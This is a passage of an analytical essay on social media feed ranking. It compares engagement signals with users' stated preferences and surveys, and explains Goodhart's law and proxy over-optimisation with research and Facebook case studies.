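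Ranking by stated preferences may not always tilt a feed towards people's own political side. Many tweets had tied scores, and Milli and colleagues broke the ties at random. When they instead favoured the less hostile tweets, the feed contained far less hostility towards the other side and no longer showed people more from their own. The pool was also very small, and engagement ranking had selected half of it. A platform can choose from thousands of posts, some of which will be polite disagreements that people are willing to read. Agan and colleagues found the opposite tilt on Facebook, where engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own race or religion and ranking by stated preferences showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, but their own race or religion more by reflex.

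### Likes, reposts and replies

Some forms of engagement may be better measures of value than others. The best evidence comes from *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026), which compared the values that people hold with the values expressed in the posts X shows them. News outlets reported the study as being about "ragebait", but it didn't measure hostility.

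In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and pleasure. A browser extension collected posts from each person's "For You" feed and from the accounts they followed, and a language model trained on human ratings judged which values each post expressed. This showed which values made X more likely to pick a followed account's post for the "For You" feed. The researchers also correlated each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts. A negative correlation means the two rankings tend to run in opposite directions.

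The correlation between people's own values and those in everything posted by the accounts they chose to follow was 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. The correlation between people's own values and those the algorithm favoured was −0.15. This mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

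The researchers then looked at what people did over the next 24 hours.

| Action | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts therefore have some convergent validity as measures of what people care about, but replies have almost none, because people often reply to argue. Yet Twitter's 2023 formula weighted replies up to 27 times as heavily as likes. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics mistakenly reported this as a comparison with retweets.

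Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, the algorithm learns from the replies, and it shows them more such posts. Epstein called it a "feedback loop of outrage baiting" when interviewed for Gault's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The loop is plausible but unproven, because the researchers observed people without changing anyone's feed, and their paper calls for an experiment to test the idea. They also had far less data for this explanation than for the mismatch between people's values and the algorithm's choices. Only 149 participants contributed the 961 likes, reposts and replies in the analysis, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, or about 65 if that share applies to those 961.

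### What happens when toxic posts disappear

Surveys and observations can show that engagement differs from what people say they want. An experiment can also change what people see and measure both what they do and how well off they are. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, conducted in the summer of 2022 with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

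Every participant installed a browser extension. After two weeks, it began hiding toxic posts and comments for a randomly chosen half of the participants, and it did so for six weeks. An algorithm estimated what share of human raters would call each text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid any text that scored above 0.3, usually in less than half a second. This removed about 7% of the posts and comments these users would have seen and lowered the average toxicity of what they did see by 73%.

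An index of their engagement, which combined time, clicks, reactions and advertisements seen, fell by 0.054 SD. Time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day. People clicked to open comment sections 24% less often on Facebook and 13% less often on Twitter. Likes and posts, which other people can see, showed little clear change. Toxic posts seem to attract attention that people would not necessarily want others to see.

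Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that lower engagement doesn't show that these users were worse off without toxic posts. They give the example of someone who hates finding toxic posts but can't resist reading the replies. More such posts would raise that person's engagement and lower their welfare. The experiment couldn't show whether many users are like this. Only about half of the participants answered the final survey. The researchers found no significant change in well-being but warn that the sample was too small to rule one out.

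The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 4,120 people, who copied out social media posts as practice for a paid task. Some saw a post expressing hatred of Black people, while others saw the same sentence with "Mondays" in place of the group. In another pair of posts, one contained a crude insult and the other a mild one. The researchers recorded whether people clicked to read the comments, which earned them nothing, and how much they would have to be paid to copy out 100 similar posts.

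People were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments on the toxic versions, an increase of 18%. If they clicked because they liked the posts, so that more clicks meant more welfare, they should have asked for less money to read more of them. Neither kind of toxic post lowered the amount people asked for. Those who saw the hateful post asked for $0.62 more, on an average of about $13.60, and the crude insult made no difference. The extra $0.62 is weak evidence of harm, since it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who had misunderstood the instructions.

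Toxic posts may do their readers some good. In a later experiment, an overlapping team hid toxic posts from some of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*). Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect, so the disruption alone doesn't explain the result.

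The researchers think that the filter cut people off from one another. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from celebrities or organisations. Among the toxic political posts that the filter removed and the researchers could assign to a side, most came from the user's own side. Reading a friend's angry post about the council is unpleasant, but it is also a way to learn what the friend is angry about.

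The two field experiments don't support a simple rule. Hiding toxic posts lowered engagement in the first and worsened mental health in the second, which is roughly what we would expect if engagement tracked welfare. But mental health is only part of welfare, and the first study shows how easily people click on things they wouldn't choose to read more of. A toxicity score also has a validity problem if it rates a stranger's abuse the same as a friend's bad temper.

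### How far to trust what people say

Defenders of engagement also reply that what people say they want is a biased measure too. Economists have generally trusted choices more than answers, because answers may fail to predict behaviour and may reflect what people think the researcher wants to hear. People can say in a survey that they dislike political quarrels without giving anything up. Milli and colleagues asked about some 20 tweets in a row, so people may also have become tired. Their question was also ambiguous, since "tweets like this" could mean the same topic, the same tone or the same author.

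This objection has some force, because convergent validity requires comparison with a well-established measure, and nobody has established that answers about single tweets measure value. When clicks and answers disagree, we can't tell from that alone which is wrong. But a wish to look respectable doesn't explain the results very well. Participants trying to look respectable would presumably have said they like to hear from both sides, whereas these participants quite openly rejected their opponents' tweets.

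*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports another set of experiments, which compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. Participants were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. But they also felt that their time had been less well spent and that the company cared less about their interests, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If people's ideals were only for show, they would have little reason to value a service more for following them. Several of these results are self-reported, so they don't settle the economists' objection, but they do suggest that clicks can be a fair measure of enjoyment while missing other things people want from a feed.

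### Impulsive and reflective wants

People can want something and also wish they didn't. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this conflict. In the model, a platform is run solely for its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive side that reacts to whatever comes next and a reflective side that weighs the benefit against other uses of the time.

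In a simple version, each post is worth *v* to the reflective side until it has had enough, and nothing afterwards. Every post also costs *W*, the value of what the person could have been doing instead. After each worthwhile post there is a probability *q* that the next will be worthwhile too, so a visit contains 1/(1 − *q*) worthwhile posts on average. Once the reflective side has had enough, it wants to stop, but at each further post there is a probability *p* that the impulsive side carries on regardless. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average. The length of the visit and its net benefit are then

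posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

Both parts of the visit increase the number of posts viewed, but the second reduces the benefit. The reflective side knows this in advance and opens the app only if the net benefit is positive. The table shows made-up cases in which a worthwhile post is worth 3 and the time it takes is worth 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed per visit | Net benefit |
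|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| More good posts | 0.95 | 0.50 | 21 | 39 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0 (would be 34) | 0 (would be −4) |

A company that tested the second and third feeds against the first would see users view almost twice as many posts per visit in both cases, although one change doubles the benefit to users and the other cuts it by more than 40%. Even a well-intentioned company couldn't tell from the number of posts viewed whether users kept scrolling on impulse or because they valued what they saw.

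In the bottom rows, as the feed becomes harder to put down, engagement keeps rising while the benefit shrinks, until the user abruptly quits. Retention gives little warning of this, because a return visit shows only that the benefit is above zero. The user in the fourth row gets almost nothing from the feed but comes back as reliably as the one in the second. Real people also open apps on impulse, which would make retention a worse measure than it is in this version of the model.

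To tell these users apart, a company needs other information, such as survey answers or the use of controls. Statistical models that combine this information with behaviour are meant to estimate the hidden value directly, but their designers still have to define value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan count only what the reflective side gains, so half an hour of silly videos that someone enjoyed but would never have planned is a loss under their definition, though many people would consider it time well spent.

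## Why a proxy gets worse when a system optimises it

Any proxy can become a less accurate measure when a system optimises it. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, for example, the number of posts viewed can be a fair measure of benefit until a company starts trying to raise it.

A validity test compares a measure with value among the posts and authors that exist at the time. The ranking system then searches for the posts with the most extreme scores, and authors start writing posts to suit it.

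### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". This is now known as Goodhart's law, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

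The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was school tests, which can be a good guide to what pupils know until high scores become the purpose of teaching. Campbell's law therefore covers harm to the process being measured as well as to the measure. If people write posts to provoke comments, the number of comments becomes a misleading measure for the company, and the feed is also worse to read.

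Neither law explains how much worse a measure will get, or why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together but need different remedies.

### Choosing the best of a thousand posts

A post's predicted engagement partly reflects its value to the reader and partly reflects everything else that makes people click. A system that picks the highest scores will pick posts that are high on both. This is the regressional mechanism, which Manheim and Garrabrant write in its simplest form as

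proxy = value + noise

On average, the chosen posts are worth less than their scores suggest. No choice of proxy avoids this unless the proxy is exact.

The shortfall is easy to calculate if proxy and value are jointly normal, which means roughly that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Let *r* be their correlation, and measure both in SDs from their averages. An item that is *z* SDs above average on the proxy then has an expected value of

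E(value | proxy = z) = r × z

The highest-scoring of 1,000 posts is about 3.24 SD above average on the proxy. If the proxy's correlation with value, *r*, is 0.2, that post's expected value is 0.2 × 3.24 = 0.65 SD above average, or about the 74th percentile. Ranking directly by value would select a post about 3.24 SD above average in value. Correlations as low as 0.2 do occur in practice. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of survey answers typically correlate with the real answers at about that level.

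| Posts to choose from | Winner's proxy score (SD) | Expected value if r = 0.7 | If r = 0.2 | If r = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.65 | −0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.40 | 0.97 | −0.97 |

As long as *r* is positive, a wider search still helps, but the gap between score and value widens and the proxy becomes worse at telling the remaining candidates apart. If *r* is 0.7 across all posts, it is only about 0.29 among the top 1% by proxy, because those posts have similar scores and differ mainly in other ways. An engineer who studied only these posts might call the proxy nearly useless, even though it had been most useful in selecting them.

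If *r* is negative, the winner is worth less than a post picked at random, and a larger pool makes the result worse. *r* may be negative for political posts. Milli and colleagues found that people wanted the political tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm less than those in the chronological set. They compared two averages rather than measuring a correlation, so the result is better evidence of the sign of *r* than of its size.

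A company can easily miss this if it calculates one correlation for all posts. Suppose *r* is 0.3 for the 90% of posts that are not political and −0.2 for the 10% that are, and the two groups have the same averages and spreads. The overall correlation is 0.25, which looks like a modest success.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, treats the regressional mechanism as the easiest to correct, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. In a ranking, the discount matters only if it differs between posts, since multiplying every score by 0.2 leaves the order unchanged. If *r* is 0.7 for recipes and 0.2 for politics, a recipe that scores 1.5 SD above the mean has an expected value of 1.05 SD, while a political post that scores 3 SD above the mean has an expected value of only 0.6 SD, so the recipe should rank higher.

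### Extreme scores, interventions and gaming

This correction fails if the relationship between proxy and value changes at high scores, which is the extremal mechanism. One cause is that the rule used to relate them is too simple. Suppose a discussion with *n* comments is worth *n* − *n*²/100 to its readers. Between 0 and 10 comments this is almost a straight line, so an analyst who had seen only threads of that size would conclude that each comment adds nearly one unit of value. But the value peaks at 50 comments, returns to zero at 100 and is −200 at 200.

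Extreme cases can also have different causes from ordinary ones. People probably watch most videos for longer when they like them, but the video with the longest viewing time may be one that kept playing after the viewer fell asleep.

In the causal mechanism, the company's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained on automated ratings, uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be long, but a system that favours length will produce longer answers that are no better. The same can happen with comments on a feed. Close friends comment on each other's posts because they care about one another, so comments are a sign of something valuable. If the company puts "What do you think?" under every post, it may get more comments without strengthening any friendships. Manheim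 and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when designers understand why the proxy used to work.

The adversarial mechanism involves other people who have their own goals and know what the company rewards. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money. Similarly, Facebook found in 2019 that people abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of its most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost material that had already attracted a lot of engagement.

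Most adaptation is less cynical than that. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which posts will spread, and that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. Experiments on a few readers' feeds largely miss such changes. The argument would therefore explain how those experiments can find little effect on political attitudes even if ranking does harm, though the article is a commentary without new measurements.

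### When optimisation is harmless and when it is ruinous

The formula *r* × *z* assumes a bell curve, in which very large errors almost never occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens when such errors do occur. It defines the proxy as value plus error and, for most of its results, assumes that value and error are unrelated.

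If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, its correlation with value among the top items falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law, in which a few are enormous, and value has an upper limit, stricter selection first raises the expected value of the chosen items and then lowers it, until they are no better than items picked at random. This happens because a fairly high score may well come from high value, but the limit on value means that an extremely high score has to come from a huge error.

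As a rough guide for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest never selecting a smaller share of items than √(1/r² − 1). With a correlation r of 0.9, that means keeping about half of them. A feed that shows someone 100 posts out of 10,000 selects the top 1%, which under this guide would require a correlation of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to want whatever it has been showing them. The designers' measure of satisfaction underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure still had a correlation of 0.8 with real satisfaction. The best version gave the user a real satisfaction score of 56,539, but the version that did best on the measure gave only 986. They don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a high correlation is not enough to make a proxy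 safe to maximise.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows a proxy's errors to be related to value. The effect is benign if the correlation between proxy and value disappears among the top items but their value keeps rising, weak if their value stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. With normal distributions, the effect is benign whenever value varies more than the error does. That condition rules out the negative correlation that political posts may have, because *r* can be negative only if errors vary more than value and are negatively correlated with it.

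In their example of a strong effect, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where value is lowest. False rumours might fit if the worst ones spread furthest. Surprisingly, value in this case falls faster when the tail is lighter, so making giant errors rarer doesn't always help.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how common heavy tails are in practice. On a feed, how common they are probably depends on the proxy. A few posts get millions of shares and most get hardly any, so total shares could contain enormous errors. Ranking formulas mostly use the probability that one reader will respond to a post, and the error is limited because a probability cannot exceed 1.

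### What the objective leaves out

Some errors arise when designers leave out things they care about, often because they can't measure them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine whose objective includes only some of the qualities its designer values. More of each quality is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. Reducing an omitted quality doesn't lower the machine's score, and it frees resources for the qualities the objective includes. The paper proves that if the process settles down, every omitted quality ends up at its lowest possible level.

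They give the example of a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The recommender maximises only the first two. The starting values below are made up, and none of the four can go below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Machine's score | Total utility |
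|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine's score and total utility rise together, so early tests would support the objective. The score does not show when they stop rising together.

The main theorem concerns worse cases, in which utility eventually falls below any given level. For every level *u*, the set of possible states with a utility of at least *u* must be closed and bounded. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are one reason this might be true. At least one omitted quality must also be able to fall far enough, and the machine must keep pushing a fixed objective towards its limit.

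Real feeds meet these conditions only partly, because unhappy users leave and companies revise their formulas, so the theorem is a poor forecast of what will happen to any particular platform. The pattern in the table requires only a trade-off and an objective that stays in place too long.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. The first is to make the machine keep every omitted quality at its current level. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, but someone has to know what those qualities are and how to hold them steady. The second is for the designer to keep updating the objective so that it contains whatever currently adds the most utility for the resources it uses. This works if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the designer to react. In the example, the designer would stop the machine when all four qualities reached 5. Platforms already revise their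 weights often, but this helps only if the revisions respond to what the old weights left out.

### Two models of ranking by engagement

Engagement can be a poor objective even if every click is a sincere choice. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that repeatedly offers a user two items, and the user picks the better one or leaves both. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − *p*)/*p* to a small share *p* of users and −1 to everyone else. If *p* is 1%, those users value a niche item at 99.

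Besbes and colleagues prove that when *p* is small enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows a niche item. Engagement measures whether users choose something, but not how much they benefit from it. When offered two popular items, users already choose one about 84% of the time. Discovering a user's passion can raise this to 100% at most, but it raises that user's benefit about fiftyfold.

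The alternative is to start with one popular and one niche item, then drop the niche items for users who don't seem to want them. For a platform that values the future almost as much as the present, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' total benefit by 53%. For one that values only the present, engagement falls by 10.6% and benefit rises by 29%. These large gains depend on the assumption that a few users benefit enormously, so they are not estimates for any real platform. The model does show that a launch test based only on engagement would reject the better policy, and that a company can therefore give up a large, unmeasured benefit to users for a tiny gain in engagement.

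Users in this model don't affect one another's feeds. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, study a feed where they do. Each user starts with a rough idea of some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and wants to learn more about it. Most prefer to click on items from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top. Some then like or share what they have read, but only if it is close to their own view, and users with extreme views do this more often. Each click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + *η*.

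When the weight *η* is large, items that extreme users share rise to the top, where moderate users click on them too. In simulations where nobody tries to mislead anyone, raising *η* from 0 to 100 increased engagement. It also increased the average distance between the truth and what people read from 2.4 to 3.6, and the distance between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8.

The result depends on who shares. If moderate people share as readily as extreme ones, a larger weight brings readers closer to the truth and to each other, because most people start out near the truth. Germano and colleagues cite Facebook data in which extreme users shared political news disproportionately often, but not sport or entertainment. The same weight could therefore improve one part of a feed and damage another. They propose taxing platforms for each like or share, possibly at a higher rate for politics,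 so that platforms choose a smaller weight.

### Quality among the most popular posts

Evidence from platforms broadly fits these models, at least for politics. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Many participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found negative correlations between engagement and quality scores. The correlations were stronger for political and health posts, and especially strong for posts that spread through long chains of shares.

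The pattern also appears among the posts with the most reach. In 2020, Facebook compared posts' reach with users' answers about whether the posts were good or bad for the world. Users were less likely than average to call posts with very high reach "good" and more likely to call them "bad", especially in the top 1–2%. In 2021 and 2022, the company published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, found that between 60% and 80% of the posts failed basic checks, for example because they were copied or came from anonymous accounts.

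Correlations of this kind are hard to estimate because researchers usually see only posts that a ranking system has already selected. Suppose engagement and quality are normally distributed and unrelated, and a feed adds them with equal weight and shows the top 10% of posts. A post that scores low on one measure is shown only if it scores very high on the other. The correlation between engagement and quality is therefore about −0.7 among the posts shown, even though it is zero among all posts.

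Comparisons with chronological feeds have a related problem, because the ranked feeds also used quality scores. Twitter users with a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts, but that may show only that the quality scores worked. A better test would rate a random sample of all eligible posts, including those the system would have ranked low. The workshop's participants thought there was often enough other evidence to infer a negative relationship, but the evidence they could cite publicly doesn't give a value of *r* for the formula.

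The "good for the world" finding holds up better as a description of what people saw, because posts with very high reach are by definition the ones the most people saw, however they got that reach. It can't show that engagement and quality conflict across all posts.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would switch from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". The feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands. Zuckerberg cited research linking contact with friends to well-being, and expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. There was also a commercial reason, according to internal documents that Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described in the Wall Street Journal in September 2021. People had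 been commenting and sharing less during 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook used a points system to measure how meaningful interactions were. Hagey and Horwitz reported that a like earned 1 point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face 5, a share without added text 5, and a substantial comment 30. Germano and colleagues add that interactions between people who weren't friends counted for 0.3 to 0.5 as much. A substantial comment to a non-friend therefore still earned 9 to 15 times as many points as a like between friends, whether it contained condolences or an insult. The score was a better measure of how much people interacted than of how meaningful those interactions were.

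Publishers and politicians soon adapted. Jonah Peretti, who ran the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that the new ranking rewarded divisive material and pressured staff to produce more of it. A BuzzFeed list of things white people say had attracted thousands of comments, while posts about animals and self-care struggled. Political parties in Europe told Facebook's researchers something similar. One Polish party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. These publishers and parties changed what the measure meant without cheating, unlike the owners of the copied pages, who arguably did cheat.

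Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. The company's surveys found little benefit to offset this. In a 2018 holdout test, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had spent six months without it. But both groups were reading posts by authors who had adapted to the new ranking, so these tests could have missed harm as well as benefit.

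Germano and colleagues looked for population-wide effects by comparing how different groups changed over time. In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't, before and after January 2018. The share of people outside the moderate political positions, which had been 36%, rose 4.6 percentage points more among those who used the internet this way. Affective polarization rose about 0.12 SD more. (Germano and colleagues report 0.9 SD, but that doesn't match their own estimates.) In the United States, the share of people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose about 7 points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media.

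These comparisons capture changes in what everyone writes, which experiments on individual readers miss, but they are weaker evidence about causes. The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook. Italy also held an election in March 2018, which may have affected internet users differently, although the estimates grew when the researchers left out the months before it. The American surveys took place at irregular intervals and have a wide margin of error.

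Facebook denied that the new ranking had divided people. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, argued in a 2021 essay that users' own choices shape their feeds, and that Facebook gains little from extreme content because advertisers don't want to appear beside it. The spokeswoman's point is fair, but an old trend can still get worse. As for Clegg's argument about advertisers, a company can have commercial reasons to dislike extreme posts while its ranking weights still promote them.

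In 2020, Facebook gave predicted reshares less weight when ranking civic and health posts. According to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend this to other posts if it would significantly reduce meaningful social interactions. In 2021, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank civic posts higher. This is close to what Germano and colleagues recommend based on their model, since it lowers the weight on sharing for political posts but not for others. Two other platforms at the workshop also had special rules for civic and health posts. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would again treat civic posts from accounts people follow more like any other post.

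## Estimating what users value from surveys, controls and behaviour

When Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank civic posts higher, it still needed a basis for ranking them. One option is to estimate how much the reader values each post. Companies have tried to estimate this by surveying users, giving them controls over the feed, and inferring statistically from their behaviour what they value.

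### Predicting the answers to a survey

Platforms can only ask about a tiny share of what people see. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and people click on fewer than 2% of those questions (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That leaves less than one answer for every 10,000 views, so a model has to predict the rest.

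Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses surveys to rank short videos. Every day, the company asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for people who don't respond and converts each answer to a yes or a no. It then trains a small model to predict that yes or no, mainly using the main system's predictions of what the viewer will do. The small model can estimate the chance of a "yes" for any viewer and video. The ranking system modestly boosts videos with a high chance and lowers those with a low chance.

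Because the small model takes predicted behaviour as its input, the survey answers largely determine the ranking weights, such as how much a predicted like counts. An engineer would otherwise have to choose these weights.

When Meta's older rules classed a video as matching someone's interests, the person agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of the matches it predicts are still wrong. In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

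Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper used item-level surveys. One reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for only 4% of the variation in answers. They can still improve a feed, because some of the errors cancel out across many posts. If predictions and answers are jointly normal, showing only the top tenth of posts by prediction raises the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations. But several platforms found that the same model performed differently across subjects, such as cats and politics. The correlation may therefore be lower than the overall 0.2 for the posts that matter most to the public.

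Random sampling is the main advantage of surveys over clicks, which come disproportionately from a few very active people. Companies can lose some of this advantage through the way they ask. Kuaishou, for example, shows its question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who swipe away at once are never asked. Li and colleagues argue that the answers are valid because satisfied viewers also engage more with the video. This gives the answers some support, but a survey that always agreed with behaviour would add no new information.

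### Choosing the question

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Workshop participants had often found that people answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. They also found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales, since most posts meet a low standard such as being worth one's time. YouTube once dealt with this by offering four favourable answers, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", and one unfavourable answer.

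In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions on a large video feed. One asked whether the video was worth the viewer's time, another whether it matched their interests, and the third how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Each question received between 58,000 and 77,000 answers across 18 countries. The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day. Their model was right 78% of the time without any survey answers and 83% of the time with the answer about returning. Adding either of the other two answers made no significant difference.

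In a 14-day test, the company's ranking took into account users' predicted answers to the question about returning. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, but reported content fell by about 1.4% and presses of "not interested" fell by 2.6%.

Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that their question is better than the other two. Its answers predict retention better, but retention is itself a proxy. Someone who expects to return to videos they wish they could stop watching would truthfully answer "very likely". The "worth your time" question may fail to predict the next day's visit because it measures something that visits don't.

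Some evidence suggests that the survey question "worth your time" measures more than enjoyment. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to this question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The model had no information about which posts were false, so the fall is a fairly independent check. But fifteen days is too short for people who post to learn what the new ranking favours.

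Facebook also asked people whether posts were "good for the world". Former employees have said that it chose this question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. The workshop's participants described the general tactic of trying different wordings until an innocuous question justifies "a more controversial intervention". A company can more easily defend demoting posts because users disapprove of them than because its staff do. The users' disapproval may be real, but if Facebook did choose the question because the answers correlated with its existing measures, that correlation can't also count as evidence that the measures are right.

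### Surveys about the whole experience

Surveys can ask about experiences that aren't tied to a single post. Meta has run a continuing survey called TRIPS, short for "tracking reach of integrity problems survey", which asks Facebook and Instagram users whether they have come across problems such as bullying, nudity, misinformation and impersonation in the past seven days. A classifier may miss harassment that depends on who is writing to whom, but the target will usually recognise it. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that its recent changes had not changed the reported frequency of bullying but had reduced its reported severity.

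Such answers can't go straight into a ranking score, since they don't show which posts to move. They work better as a check on a change a company has already made, provided the question is specific. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works". It is far easier for a company to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, and see the difference in a survey, than to raise general well-being.

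Outsiders can run this kind of survey too. The University of Southern California's Neely Center follows a nationally representative sample of 1,965 American adults for its *Social Media Index* (2023). It asks whether, on each service they use, they have had a negative experience, seen content they considered bad for the world, learned something useful or felt meaningfully connected to others. About 60% had learned something useful or important on at least one platform in the previous 28 days, according to *Has social media become more (or less) informative in the last year?*, an analysis of the index. The Neely Center (2024) reported that, as of December 2024, X, Facebook, Reddit and TikTok still tended to produce more bad experiences than text messages, video calls or more specialised platforms such as LinkedIn and Pinterest.

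The index asks users of competing services the same questions, which no company's own survey does for the public. Its estimates are imprecise, however. If 200 respondents use a small platform and 30% of them report a bad experience, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points in either direction. *How Have Social Media Experiences Changed from March-September 2023* found no significant change over that period, on any service, in the share of users who had learned something. Differences between services are also hard to attribute to ranking. For example, text messages have no ranking system, but they also come mostly from people the reader knows. Researchers can isolate the effect of ranking by using the same questions to measure outcomes in experiments that change only the ranking.

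### Controls and the people who use them

User controls are cheaper than surveys because people volunteer the information, but very few people use them. In an interview, Jonathan Stray, one of Cunningham's co-authors, put the share at 1% or 2% of users (Hendrix, 2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*).

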